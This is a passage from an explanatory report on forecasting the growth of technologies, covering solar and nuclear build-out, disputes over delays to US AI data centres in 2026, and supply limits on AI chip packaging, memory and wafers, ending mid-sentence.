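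The ceiling is so hard to estimate because it depends on a small difference between two growth rates. *What do adoption patterns of solar panels observed so far tell about* (2019) gives the relation for a similar model. In the notation above, if $r$ is the current growth rate,

$$L = \frac{k}{k - r}\,P.$$

If a market with 100 GW began by growing 50% a year and now grows 40%, the formula gives a ceiling of 500 GW. If it now grows 45%, the ceiling is 1,000 GW, and at 49% it is 5,000 GW. A single subsidy cut can easily change growth by more than the nine points between the lowest and highest of these rates. If growth has not slowed at all, the formula gives no finite ceiling.

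Rypdal (2017), in *Can Limits to Growth in the Renewable Energy Sector be Inferred*, argued that the world data at the time could not show whether growth was logistic or exponential. He was right about this, although the journal did not accept his revised paper.

Extending exponential growth can be just as misleading. *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015) extended solar energy's 1983 to 2013 growth rate of 42.5% a year and calculated that solar would supply 20% of the world's energy in 2027. The calculation was meant to show what past trends would allow, and the paper warned that solar would need supporting technologies once it became a major source. In 2025 solar supplied just over 8% of the world's electricity, and a smaller share of its energy.

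In *Probabilistic projections of global wind and solar power growth*, Jakhmola, Jewell and colleagues tested these methods with data up to 2015 and compared their results for 2023 with what happened.

| Method | Solar share of electricity, 2023 | Onshore wind share, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic curve | 1.5% | 5% |
| Exponential curve | 12% | 13% |
| Their own model | 4.8% | 7.8% |
| Actual | 5.3% | 7% |

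Forecasts from the same solar data differed by a factor of eight, depending on the curve. The outcome did at least fall between the forecasts from the two simple curves, which is a good reason to run both.

Their own model starts from individual countries. They simulated 13,000 worlds of 150 countries each, in which countries take up a technology at different times and some grow in two bursts. They then trained a machine-learning program to predict each world's later total from its early national records. The model estimates the peak growth rate and treats the ceiling as a by-product, because fitted peak rates change much less than fitted ceilings when new data arrive. Its success in the test is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers chose between versions partly by how well each reproduced the past.

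The model's median forecast is that solar will supply 12.3% of the world's electricity in 2030. Solar supplied just over 8% in 2025, so the forecast implies that its share will grow by less than 0.9 percentage points a year. Its share grew by at least 1.3 points a year between 2023 and 2025. The IEA's main scenario is now above the model's 75th percentile.

### The fastest growth countries have achieved

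National records offer another outside view, because countries that have passed their fastest growth are examples of how fast growth can get. *National growth dynamics of wind and solar power* (Cherp, Vinichenko and colleagues, 2021) looked for countries where growth had stabilised after its initial acceleration. At its fastest, onshore wind in the typical country added generation equal to 0.8% of total electricity supply a year, with the middle half of countries between 0.6% and 1.1%. For solar, the figure was 0.6%, with a range of 0.4–0.9%. Countries that started later moved through the early stages sooner, but their growth had not peaked at higher rates.

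They compared these rates with scenarios for limiting global warming to 1.5°C. In some of these scenarios, solar grows worldwide by more than 3.3% of supply a year. Cherp said in *Expansion of wind and solar power too slow to stop climate change* (2021) that Germany was the only larger country to have sustained onshore wind growth at the rate the median climate scenario required worldwide.

This base rate soon proved too low for solar. After 2023, the world gained at least 1.3 points a year, more than twice the peak of the typical country in the study, although the two measures are not identical. One likely cause is that the study covered only countries where growth had stabilised. This left out countries where growth was still accelerating, and most of the early adopters had bought panels when they were expensive. Growth that has stabilised can also speed up again. Jakhmola and colleagues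 show that Greece, the Netherlands, Australia and China had later bursts of wind or solar growth that were faster than the first, while later bursts in Mexico, the United States, India and Japan were similar or slower.

The record is more useful for judging extreme claims. To add 3.3% of its electricity supply from solar every year, the whole world would still have to build at well above the pace of 2023–2025, and the market shrank in 2026.

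### France's reactors and those built since

France's nuclear programme was the fastest national expansion of a new source of electricity in this comparison, and it used some of the largest machines. In March 1974, after oil prices had quadrupled, the French government decided to build nuclear reactors as fast as industry could supply them. Nuclear power produced about 8% of France's electricity that year and about 75% in 1990, a gain of more than four percentage points a year. One state-owned utility, EDF, ordered reactors in long series of the same design from one main supplier. More than forty reactors started producing electricity during the 1980s. The earlier ones took five or six years to build, so in 1979 a forecaster could have seen most of the programme in the orders for reactors but little of it in electricity output.

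Construction slowed with the final four reactors, which had a new design and took about nine to thirteen years each. France already had more capacity than it needed by then. In 2010 the researcher Arnulf Grubler reported that construction costs per kilowatt had risen substantially over the programme, after adjusting for inflation. Later work using figures from France's public auditor found a smaller rise, and some savings when EDF repeated a design.

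World nuclear capacity followed a similar course. According to Hansen and colleagues, it rose from 133 GW in 1980 to 246 GW in 1985 and 318 GW in 1990, but had reached only 373 GW by 2012. Nuclear power's share of world electricity rose from about 8% to about 15% between 1980 and 1985, roughly as fast as solar's share has grown since 2023. The accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, slower growth in demand and rising costs ended the expansion almost everywhere.

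Build times for recent reactors vary widely, even for a single design. Build times here are the years from the start of construction to the first connection to the grid.

| Reactor | Design | Started | Connected | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olkiluoto 3, Finland | EPR | 2005 | 2022 | 17 |
| Flamanville 3, France | EPR | 2007 | 2024 | 17 |
| Taishan 1, China | EPR | 2009 | 2018 | 9 |
| Sanmen 1, China | AP1000 | 2009 | 2018 | 9 |
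| Vogtle 3, United States | AP1000 | 2013 | 2023 | 10 |
| Fuqing 5, China | Hualong One | 2015 | 2020 | 6 |

Flamanville's estimated cost rose from €3.3 billion to about €13 billion, and that of the two new Vogtle reactors from about $14 billion to more than $30 billion. China built the EPR in about half the time that Finland and France needed, but its first AP1000 took almost as long as the American one, so Chinese builders can also face long delays. They are fastest with designs close to ones they have built many times. China has also kept experienced crews together by continuing to build reactors, while Finland, France and the United States had each gone many years without starting one before these projects.

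In 2014 Benjamin Sovacool, Alex Gilbert and Daniel Nugent published data on overruns in 401 electricity projects in 57 countries. The 180 nuclear reactors cost on average 117% more than planned and took 64% longer. The 39 solar projects went over budget by about 1%. Part of this difference arises because it is much easier to quote a price for a job that will take a year than for a longer one.

### Small units and large projects

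The usual explanation for these records is the size of the unit. Wilson, Grubler and colleagues (2020), in *Granular technologies to accelerate decarbonization*, call a technology granular if its units are small, cheap and easy to multiply, and lumpy if they are large, expensive and indivisible. They treat this as a continuum, with solar panels, heat pumps and electric bicycles near the granular end and nuclear power and carbon capture near the lumpy end.

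Technologies built in many small units allow more rounds of learning than those built in a few large ones. The 605 GW of solar in 2025 came to more than a billion panels at about 550 watts each, and a manufacturer can test a change on one production line and copy it to the others within months. France built 58 reactors in its main fleet, which is fewer than six doublings of cumulative production even if they had all shared one design. When each reactor takes ten years to build, engineers can apply the lessons of a finished reactor only to those started at least a decade after it.

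Work on small units can also proceed in parallel. Crews can install different rows of a solar farm at the same time, and the owner can start selling electricity from the first rows while crews finish the rest. A late delivery delays only part of the farm. A reactor produces no electricity until every essential part works, so one late part can delay the whole plant.

To test the idea, Wilson and colleagues compared technologies used in homes, transport, industry, electricity generation and energy supply. They plotted unit size or unit cost against one outcome at a time. Wilson (2023), in *Granular technologies to accelerate decarbonisation*, reports that more granular technologies spread faster, fell in cost more quickly and carried less investment risk. They also did better on efficiency gains, access, jobs, social returns and avoiding lock-in to old equipment.

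Comparing two variables cannot separate the effect of unit size from the effects of other factors that go with it. Reactors are large, but they also face strict safety rules, public opposition and long gaps between orders, and governments rather than households usually decide whether to build them. France in the 1980s and China today show that a buyer who keeps ordering the same design can overcome some of the disadvantages of size. The two EPRs in Europe are almost identical to the one at Taishan, so size cannot explain why the European ones took eight years longer.

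Small units may also depend on large ones. Nuno Bento, one of Wilson's co-authors, said that small-scale innovations "are not a panacea" (IIASA (2020)). Solar panels need an electricity network, and transmission lines are large custom projects, each with its own route, permits and opponents. The IEA expects solar additions to stall because of the grid, which would be a case of a lumpy technology limiting the growth of a granular one.

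The size of the units also affects which evidence helps a forecaster. Reactors take so long to build that a list of those under construction sets a fairly firm upper limit on new nuclear capacity for the next five years, although many will open late. Solar projects can go from decision to operation in a year or two, so a list of current projects misses much of what builders will install by the fifth year. Even so, Jakhmola and colleagues think that such lists usually give better forecasts than their own model over periods shorter than five years.

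## AI data centres in the United States

A data centre is a building or campus full of servers, and developers state its size as the electric power it can draw. One gigawatt is roughly what a million American homes use. A data centre takes longer to build than a solar farm and less time than a reactor. Construction usually takes more than a year, so a forecaster who knew in February 2026 which sites were under construction should have had a fair idea of what would open by December. Yet firms that track such sites disagreed throughout the spring about whether half of the capacity planned for 2026 would be late.

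### The claim that half would be late

The dispute began with Olivia Wang, an analyst at Sightline Climate, which sells data on energy projects. In *Data center outlook*, Wang (2026) counted 777 data centres larger than 50 megawatts (MW) that developers had announced since 2024, totalling 190 gigawatts (GW). About 140 of them, with at least 16 GW, were due to open in 2026, but only about 5 GW was under construction. About 11 GW showed no visible progress, although a data centre typically takes 12–18 months to build. Delays had affected 26% of the capacity expected in 2025. Given that record, Wang wrote, it would not be surprising if 30–50% of the capacity due in 2026 were delayed.

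Reporters changed what the forecast covered as it spread. Hiar (2026), in *Data center construction delays grow*, gave it as a share of projects rather than of capacity. Sims, in *Nearly half of US data centers planned for 2026 are facing delays*, described the 140 projects as American, but Latitude Media had reported that the count was global.

| Sightline's figure | What it covers |
|---|---|
| At least 16 GW due in 2026, about 140 projects | The world |
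| About 12 GW due in 2026 | The United States |
| About 5 GW under construction | The world, mostly the United States |
| 26% late in 2025 | The world; a share of capacity in Sightline's own text, of 110 projects in the press |

Even if half of the 16 GW slipped, 2026 would be a record year for new capacity. Nearly 6 GW opened in 2025, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays*, so the 8–11 GW left after Sightline's allowance for delays would be between a third and almost 90% more. Wang told Axios that she also expected a record.

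Wang's forecast also fits badly with her construction figures. If only 5 GW was under construction in February and a build takes at least a year, about 70% of the planned capacity should have missed the deadline. To keep delays within 30–50%, developers would have had to start and finish another 3–6 GW in ten months. Wang seems to have started from the previous year's rate of delay and raised it, arguing that the 2025 projects had faced easier conditions. That is an outside view with a reference class of one year. In July, *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) reported the same estimate from Currence, apparently Sightline under a new name. The main figures had not changed since February, so the article added no evidence from the five months of construction in between.

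SynMax, which sells analysis of satellite images, told the Financial Times in April that it expected nearly 40% of the projects due in 2026 to be more than three months late. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* describes how SynMax looked for cleared land and foundations, then checked them against permits, public statements and interviews. One of its examples was a 1.4 GW campus in Shackelford County, Texas, part of OpenAI's Stargate programme of very large data centres. Oracle was to equip the campus for OpenAI in the second half of 2026. In early April, land had been cleared for six of the ten buildings, and one showed signs of work. SynMax thought one building might open by the end of the year but considered 2027 more realistic. It also saw only one building going up at a 1.2 GW Stargate site in Milam County, Texas.

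OpenAI, Oracle and the developer of the Milam site replied that construction was on schedule. Construction executives on OpenAI-linked sites said they could not find enough electricians and pipe fitters. InfoCom's *Οι καθυστερήσεις στα έργα data center απειλούν την ανάπτυξη της AI* (2026) reported that competition for these workers was raising labour costs by up to 30%.

### SemiAnalysis's rebuttal

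In June, the research firm SemiAnalysis published a response. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) argued that Sightline had used the wrong denominator, because its list included many projects that nobody with experience would have expected in 2026. For example, a company called Energy Abundance had announced a 5 GW campus called Data City, with 300 MW to open that year. Its website had little more than a contact button, and satellite images showed no work at the planned location, so there was little reason to expect those 300 MW in 2026 or to count them as delayed.

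They also thought Sightline had missed much of the construction under way. By their count, the two largest cloud companies alone were building more than 5 GW for their own use. A separate forecast from 451 Research, reported by S&P Global (2026), makes this plausible. It implies that data centres' demand for utility power would rise by about 3.6 GW each in Virginia and Texas during 2026, though that includes demand from small sites and from older ones filling up.

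SemiAnalysis's forecast for the end of 2026 had changed in six months by about 1% for the big cloud companies' own North American sites, and by less than 5% for sites that developers build and rent out. These small changes don't show that the forecast is accurate, since a forecast can stay the same and still be wrong. Outsiders cannot check the totals because only paying clients can see them. The article also counts as a success SemiAnalysis's prediction that CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI computing power, would have 1.7 GW running by the end of 2026. As of June, the prediction matched only CoreWeave's own guidance.

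Sightline, SynMax and SemiAnalysis all sell data on these projects. Sightline used its delay forecast to launch a newsletter, and SemiAnalysis repeatedly advertises its forecasting model in its rebuttal. Oxford Smith School's *35-50% of planned AI data centres are behind schedule* (2026), an academic paper with a finding similar to Sightline's, presents research funded by Marex, a financial firm that trades commodities. The paper argues that copper and transformer prices are following announcements rather than deliveries.

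Much of the disagreement between Sightline and SemiAnalysis arises because they estimated different quantities. Sightline estimated what share of announced capacity would open on time, while SemiAnalysis estimated how much capacity would open. When a developer announces a campus it will never build, the share falls but the amount of capacity that opens does not change.

### What counts as a project

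Announcing a data centre costs very little. In April 2026 the operator of the main Texas grid was assessing requests to connect more than 410 GW of large users, over 87% of it for data centres. The grid's highest demand ever was about 85 GW. According to Latitude Media, developers often announce several projects at once to find out which can get permits and power soonest, so some of the requests are alternatives to one another. Texas has since begun to ask for proof of control over the land and a study fee of at least $100,000, and speculative requests have slowed. New announcements were already falling elsewhere. American developers added 25 GW to their plans in the last quarter of 2025, half as much as in the quarter before (Munis, 2026), though this fall has almost no bearing on how much capacity opens in 2026.

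Knuhtsen and colleagues take a project seriously once it has at least two of three things: land, a source of power and approved permits. Orders for equipment with long delivery times are also a good sign, because they require a deposit. Another filter is the developer's track record. Data Center Richness describes how Aurora Energy Research applies it to 277 GW of planned capacity, and Wang too found that newer and smaller developers were late most often.

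Even "under construction" has no settled meaning.

| Source of the count | Date | Under construction |
|---|---|---|
| Sightline | February 2026 | about 5 GW |
| CBRE, a property firm | End of 2025 | 5.99 GW |
| Tracker quoted by FXStreet | September 2026 | 20.6 GW |
| ABI Research | November 2026 | 70 GW |

The CBRE figure comes from Business Report's *Is America’s data center boom slowing down?*, and the others from FXStreet (2026) and ABI Research's *2026 U.S. Midterm Elections to Slow New Data Center Construction* (2026). CBRE and ABI Research both cover the United States, yet ABI's number is almost twelve times as large as CBRE's. Eleven months of new work cannot explain the difference. More likely, some counts include a whole campus as soon as the first building starts. Cloudburst, a developer in San Marcos, Texas, broke ground in November 2025 on the first 50 MW of a planned 1.2 GW,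 so that site can add 0.05 GW or 1.2 GW to a total, depending on the method.

Cancellations are also hard to count. According to Sightline Climate, OpenAI and Oracle dropped a plan to expand their campus at Abilene, Texas, from 1.2 GW to 2 GW after disputes over financing and changes in OpenAI's forecasts of its needs. Epoch AI, a research institute that follows the largest sites, now lists an Abilene expansion with Microsoft as owner and user, so the cancellation may not have reduced total US capacity.

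### Roofs and chillers

Epoch works from satellite images, permits and company statements. Cooling equipment is the most useful thing to look for, because nearly all the electricity servers use becomes heat, and the chillers that remove the heat are large and stand outdoors. Epoch uses the number and type of chillers to estimate how much computing equipment the building can hold. The whole facility draws about 1.3 times as much power as that equipment, so a 1 GW site has roughly 770 MW for computing.

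Epoch AI estimates when a data centre building will start running from its stage of construction. It assumes this happens 150 days after builders finish the roof, the usual time for fitting out the interior, installing the racks and connecting the network. If the cooling or power equipment is still missing by then, Epoch doesn't count the building as running until it appears. The rule can also be used to check promised dates, since a building due to run by 31 December needs its roof by about 3 August.

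True cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice Epoch's estimate, depending on how fast the operator runs the fans, but the estimates have been more accurate than that in practice. They were nearly perfect in the two cases where Epoch knew the real capacity, and differed by a factor of 1.5 or less where it had another figure to compare, such as the number of chips. True capacity for a site estimated at 600 MW is therefore probably about 400–900 MW. Companies add to the confusion by using "operational" for anything from the first live power supply to a working cluster of chips.

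### What had opened by late 2026

The national totals don't settle the dispute. Vincent (2026), in *CBRE*, reported 10.9 GW of capacity in the main American markets in the first half of 2026, and FXStreet reported 12 GW running in September out of 148 GW announced. Both totals measure existing capacity rather than how much opened on time during the year, so individual sites are a better test.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) predicted in November 2025 when five sites would reach 1 GW. In June 2026, Epoch published the sites' computing capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same capacity.

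| Site | 1 GW expected | End of 2025 | End of May 2026 | Next step expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle (Amazon) | January 2026 | 470,000 | 690,000 | 820,000 in June |
| Colossus 2 (xAI) | February | 280,000 | 560,000 | 1.1 million in July |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | March | 370,000 | 370,000 | 740,000 in June |
| Prometheus (Meta) | May | 92,000 | 760,000 | 840,000 in August |
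| Abilene (Oracle, for OpenAI) | July | 250,000 | 510,000 | 1.0 million in November |

Abilene's planned 1.2 GW should hold about a million H100-equivalents, which gives a rough way to convert these figures into power. At that rate, Prometheus had about 0.9 GW in May and was close to schedule. Colossus 2 had about 0.7 GW three months after its predicted date, and Fairwater Atlanta had about 0.45 GW two months after its date. Epoch's margin of error could account for the shortfall at Colossus 2 but not at Fairwater Atlanta. The conversion doesn't work for New Carlisle, which uses Amazon's own chips. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin seems to have opened within weeks of its predicted date of March 2026.

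Even a careful tracker's dates for well-financed sites slipped by some months. But the five sites' combined computing capacity still grew from about 1.5 million H100-equivalents to 2.9 million in five months.

The individual predictions by SynMax and SemiAnalysis hold up well. Epoch's June estimate shows no capacity at Shackelford before January 2027, which supports SynMax against Oracle and OpenAI. SemiAnalysis says it warned clients in autumn 2025 that the developer Core Scientific would not deliver the 250 MW it had promised CoreWeave by the end of that year. Bisnow reported that CoreWeave then cut its revenue forecast because an unnamed developer had delivered late. By Epoch's figures, Core Scientific's site in Denton, Texas, ended 2025 with about a sixth of the capacity it was due to have six months later.

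Sightline's 30–50% estimate is still unproven as a share of capacity, though its expectation of a record year looks sound. SemiAnalysis was right that Sightline's list overstated the problems, but nobody outside the firm can yet say whether its total was right. A fair test would have needed a list of sites, with dates and megawatts, fixed in January 2026.

### How fast the largest sites grow

Sightline's figure of 12–18 months covers only construction. Knuhtsen and colleagues say a data centre can take more than four years, counting from the purchase of land. Among the sites Epoch followed in 2025, the time from the start of construction to 1 GW ranged from 1 to 3.6 years, and the one-year figure was xAI's own projection for Colossus 2. Epoch AI (2025) concluded that gigawatt sites can take two years or less. A campus opens building by building, so it first receives power before it reaches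 full capacity.

The record for the largest site has grown steadily all the same. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts its doubling time at ten months for power and seven months for computing capacity. Over a year that means

$$2^{12/10} \approx 2.3 \quad\text{and}\quad 2^{12/7} \approx 3.3,$$

so the record site gets about 1.4 times as much computing from each watt every year, mainly through newer chips. A forecaster who applied the computing trend to electricity demand would come out far too high within two or three years.

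The projects that Epoch could see in June 2026 fell short of the trend. After Colossus 2, at 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July, the next record on Epoch's list was 2 million in October 2027, when a seven-month doubling time implies nearly 4 million. By January 2028 the list reached 3.7 million, compared with about 5 million on the trend line. Growth may be about to slow, but Epoch's list, like the lists of solar projects, probably lacks sites that builders can still start and finish in time.

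### Nebius in New Jersey

Nebius, which rents out AI computing power, is to have 300 MW in a New Jersey data centre built by DataOne, a developer that had no record of such projects in the United States. In March 2025, DataOne planned to save time with precast walls and prefabricated parts, and spoke of finishing the first phase in four months. Knuhtsen and colleagues compared DataOne's promises with satellite images.

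| Date | Promised in March 2025 | Delivered |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 25 MW | 0 |
| September 2025 | 50 MW | 0 |
| October 2025 | 50 MW | 25 MW |
| December 2025 | 100 MW | 25 MW |
| January or February 2026 | 100 MW | 50 MW |

In June the developer moved the first delivery to August, and an executive later blamed late shipments from a few suppliers. In September he wrote that the full 50 MW was about to be ready, but the images from that month show chillers for only 25 MW going onto the roof. The second batch was still not in place in mid-December. The shell had gone up very quickly, but installing the electrical and cooling systems took much longer, so a finished roof alone is a poor guide to when a site will run.

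By the end of the year Nebius had a quarter of the promised megawatts. Customers also got about a quarter of the promised use between August and December, around 50 megawatt-months instead of about 200, if each promise fell due at the end of its month. The first 50 MW took 10–11 months, which Knuhtsen and colleagues still call very fast for the industry. The project was late mostly because the schedule had been close to impossible.

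### Oracle and STACK in New Mexico

A Stargate campus in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, had trouble with permits and a pipeline, whereas DataOne's troubles were on the building site. STACK Infrastructure is developing the campus for Oracle. Construction was publicly scheduled to start in late 2025, and operations a year later. The campus was to generate its own electricity with gas turbines in two separate plants.

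A plant that can emit 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year counts as a major source of pollution and faces a stricter review. The applicant asked for limits of 248.90 and 249.97 tons for its two plants. In December 2025 state regulators replied that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons, and that limits so close to the threshold would be impossible to enforce. In March, after receiving about 7,155 public comments, they postponed their decision from April to July and ordered a hearing.

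Oracle withdrew the turbine applications on 27 April and switched to fuel cells, which make electricity from gas without burning it and would emit about 37 tons. That dealt with the air permit, but fuel cells also need gas, and the site had no pipeline. The planned pipeline would carry 400,000 dekatherms a day, which is about 4.9 GW of heat, or some 2.4 GW of electricity if the fuel cells convert half of it.

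The pipeline company had contracted to start deliveries on 15 August 2026 and applied in January for fast approval by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which licenses such lines. In March the state refused to let it cross public land. In April FERC's own staff objected that the state's historic preservation office had not signed off. The company failed to resolve the objection within the 30 days allowed, and on 15 May FERC opened a full review. Knuhtsen and colleagues moved their date for first power from 2027 to 2029. In June, Oracle was still telling investors to expect delivery in the first half of 2027.

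The 2029 date is one firm's estimate, and regulators could move faster, but Oracle's date depends on a pipeline that had no approved route. The case shows why a project with money and a customer can lose years at once. Replacing the turbines removed one long lead time, but the project still cannot start until the pipeline is built.

### Transformers, turbines and the grid

| Item | Lead time in 2026 |
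|---|---|
| Grid connection, in several metropolitan areas | 7–10 years |
| Transformer bushings from one key supplier | 3–5 years |
| Main equipment lines at GE Vernova, Hitachi Energy and Mitsubishi Electric | 3–4 years |
| Gas turbines ordered in 2025 | Delivery in 2028–2030 |
| Most other critical electrical equipment | More than 1 year |

The turbine dates are from Tom's Hardware and the rest from Knuhtsen and colleagues. All of these times, except perhaps the last, are longer than it takes to construct the building. Chips and memory have separate queues.

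Large companies now routinely order equipment before they have a project for it, which is the simplest way around long lead times. If a transformer takes three years to arrive and is ordered two years before construction starts, it arrives a year into construction and causes no delay. These companies also buy from Chinese manufacturers, often through brokers, and have whole sections of buildings made in factories, which reduces the number of electricians needed on site.

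Suppliers ration their output through prepayments. Buyers of on-site power systems now usually pay a deposit of 10–15% for a place in the queue. This favours the buyers with the most cash, which probably helps explain why newcomers are so often late, but it does not increase total output. New factories add capacity, but they take two or three years to open. A transformer plant that Hitachi Energy announced for South Boston, Virginia, in September 2025 should open in 2028.

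To get grid power, some developers buy land that already has a connection. Meta is paying the utility Entergy to build a dedicated power plant. Many others plan to generate their own power. Axios' *A stunning U.S. gas build-out is coming — maybe* (2026) reported that by mid-2026 American developers had plans for 189 GW of gas power at data centres, about twice as much as six months earlier. Jenny Martos of Global Energy Monitor, who compiled the figures, said it was almost impossible to guess which proposals were real. Most of this capacity cannot open soon, because turbine makers are delivering 2025 orders as late as 2030. Only 3% of the projects due in 2026 were designed to rely entirely on their own power, according to Latitude Media.

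Local opposition may matter more from 2027. Knuhtsen and colleagues argued in June that bans had mostly come in places where developers were building little, such as Maine, where less than 5 MW was planned and the governor vetoed a statewide ban. By November, ABI Research counted more than 500 counties and municipalities that had restricted or banned data centres during the year. It still expected sites already under construction to go ahead largely as planned.

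### Colossus

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, built its first Colossus data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, faster than almost anyone had thought possible. By its own account the first 100,000 chips were running after 122 days, and Epoch's record has the site at that size on 2 September 2024.

xAI saved much of the time by taking over an empty appliance factory, which already had walls and a roof, and by not waiting for grid power. The regional power supplier approved 150 MW for the site only in November 2024, and in the meantime xAI brought in gas turbines on trailers. In spring 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, which opposed the project, counted 35 turbines in aerial photographs, none of which had an air permit. xAI and local officials held that temporary turbines did not need one for their first year. The county's health department permitted 15 of them in July 2025, about ten months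 after the chips had started running. The faster schedule exposed residents of nearby neighbourhoods, which already had poor air, to turbine exhaust.

xAI's second site, Colossus 2, took longer than its first. Epoch's record of the site begins on 28 February 2025 and shows the first computing capacity by 19 October, less than eight months later. xAI planned to reach 1 GW within twelve months, but that seems to have slipped to about sixteen. Colossus 2 was nevertheless the largest AI data centre in the world by November 2026.

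The 122-day figure depends on an empty factory of the right size, turbines that could be delivered at once, and officials who let them run before the paperwork was complete, so it does not show that any rich company can now do the same. Oracle also chose gas, in New Mexico, but it applied for its air permits before generating any power and had withdrawn the applications five months later.

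## Chips and memory for AI to 2030

Almost all the chips in Colossus 2 and its rivals depend on a few companies, most of them in East Asia, and adding capacity takes years. An AI chip consists mainly of a logic die, which does the arithmetic, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it, which hold the data. Packaging joins the two on a base with very fine wiring. According to Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints*, factories make the logic dies about 16 weeks before a finished chip ships and package them about eight weeks before, so most of the chips that companies will sell in early 2027 were already in production by December 2026.

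### Packaging

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) packages most AI chips with a process called CoWoS. It doesn't publish its capacity, so the figures below are analysts' estimates. The estimates up to 2025 come from Epoch, and the 2026 estimate comes from TrendForce (2026).

| End of year | CoWoS wafers a month at TSMC |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 |
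| 2026 (estimated in June) | 120,000–140,000 |

Packaging firms other than TSMC may add capacity for 50,000–60,000 wafers a month. TrendForce reported that demand exceeded supply by about 20% in June and that investors expected the gap to shrink to about 10% by the end of the year. Borecraft's *TSMC is ramping 2nm at five fab phases in year one* (2026) gives TSMC's planned growth as 80% a year through 2027, which would mean roughly 230,000 wafers a month by the end of that year.

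Packaging can grow this fast partly because TSMC can reuse buildings. In 2024 it bought a factory that had made LCD screens, and Borecraft expects that site to pass 40,000 wafers a month by late 2026, a little over two years after the purchase. The machines still take more than a year to arrive after they are ordered. In 2024, TrendForce reported that TSMC had already ordered its 2026 equipment and that equipment suppliers were almost fully booked for 2025.

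Forecasts have been both too high and too low. In 2024 TrendForce forecast 80,000 wafers a month for 2025, which was slightly too high. In June 2025 DIGITIMES forecast 88,000 for the end of 2026 and thought shortages unlikely. That forecast was too low, mainly because DIGITIMES underestimated demand. It expected Nvidia's growth to slow and export controls to cut sales to China.

Growth in wafers also overstates growth in the number of chips, because packages are getting larger. Engineers measure packages in reticles, a reticle being the largest area a lithography machine can expose at once. An Epoch AI report on Huawei gives TSMC's largest package as 5.5 reticles in 2026, 9.5 in 2027 and 14 in 2028. If every customer moved from the 2026 size to the 2028 size, each wafer would yield about 40% as many packages. If wafer output also grew 80% a year for those two years, the number of packages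 would rise by only about 27%, although each package would do far more computing.

### High-bandwidth memory

SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Micron estimated the HBM market at $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025. Epoch found that the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's HBM and CoWoS packaging capacity in 2025 but only about 12% of its advanced logic wafers, so memory and packaging were the bottlenecks that year.

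Memory makers first expanded HBM output quickly by switching production lines over from ordinary memory. This takes capacity from phones and computers, and further growth requires new factories. Micron began building one in Idaho in late 2023 and said in December 2025 that it expected the first wafers in mid-2027, almost four years after construction began. By early 2026, SK Hynix planned to open a large new site at Yongin in 2027, Samsung planned another factory for 2028, and Micron planned a second Idaho plant for late 2028 and one in New York for about 2030. Micron forecast an HBM market of about $100 billion in 2028, which implies growth in value of roughly 40% a year, about half the rate TSMC plans for packaging.

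Total computing power can grow faster than memory supply for a while if designers build chips with more computing power per gigabyte of memory. The added computing power helps less with tasks that spend most of their time fetching data, including much of the work of running a trained AI model.

### Wafers and lithography machines

TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced logic wafers, with Samsung and Intel far behind. TweakTown's *TSMC can't keep up with AI chip demand* quotes TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, as saying that a new plant takes two to three years to build and another year or two to expand production.

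TSMC is adding a small amount of capacity for the newest AI chips by converting machines from its older 5-nanometre process to the 3-nanometre process those chips use. (The names mark generations of technology and no longer measure anything on the chip.) Supply-chain sources in Wccftech's *TSMC 3nm & 2nm Wafer Output To Be Boosted By 20%* (2026) expected TSMC to make 180,000 wafers a month on the 3-nanometre process by the end of 2026, up from an earlier plan of 150,000, and nearly 100,000 a month on the 2-nanometre process.

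TSMC has nearly 20 chip and packaging plants in development for later years, 13 of them in Taiwan, according to Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC's A.I. Demand Surges* (2026). TSMC expects its annual 2-nanometre capacity to more than double in 2027. New 3-nanometre plants are due in Tainan and Arizona in 2027, and in Tainan and Japan in 2028.

SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* estimates that AI demand will equal 86% of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2027, leaving little for phones and ordinary processors. The bottleneck is therefore spreading from packaging and memory to wafers.

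The finest patterns on these wafers require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Delivery usually takes more than a year, partly because the mirrors are hard to produce. In 2022 ASML planned capacity for 90 machines a year by 2025 or 2026, but it sold only 44 in 2024, when orders were weak. It could therefore increase production when orders reached a record €13 billion in the last quarter of 2025. ASML also sells a newer type, High-NA, but TSMC plans to adopt it only in 2030, according to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026). A shortage of High-NA machines would therefore hardly affect TSMC's output this decade.

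### Why suppliers hold back

In November 2025 Wei said that TSMC's advanced capacity was about three times short of what its major customers planned to use, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC says advanced node capacity falls short of AI demand* (2025). A supplier has good reason not to build all the capacity its customers ask for, because competing customers may be planning to serve the same users, and buyers who expect rationing tend to ask for more than they need, much as developers in Texas filed several grid requests for one project.

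Memory makers still have the last glut in mind. Prices collapsed after the pandemic boom. SK Hynix had an operating loss of 7.7 trillion won in 2023, and Micron lost $5.8 billion in its 2023 financial year. SK Hynix suspended work on a new factory during the slump and restarted it in 2024. That factory now makes HBM, which the company could have sold earlier if it had kept building.

The rule for unequal costs from the missile estimates explains why buyers and suppliers disagree even when they share a forecast. Suppose each unit of missing capacity costs a memory maker $2 in lost profit, and each idle unit costs it $3, because spare supply also lowers the price of everything else it sells. It should build for the level of demand that has a

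$$\frac{2}{2+3} = 40\%$$

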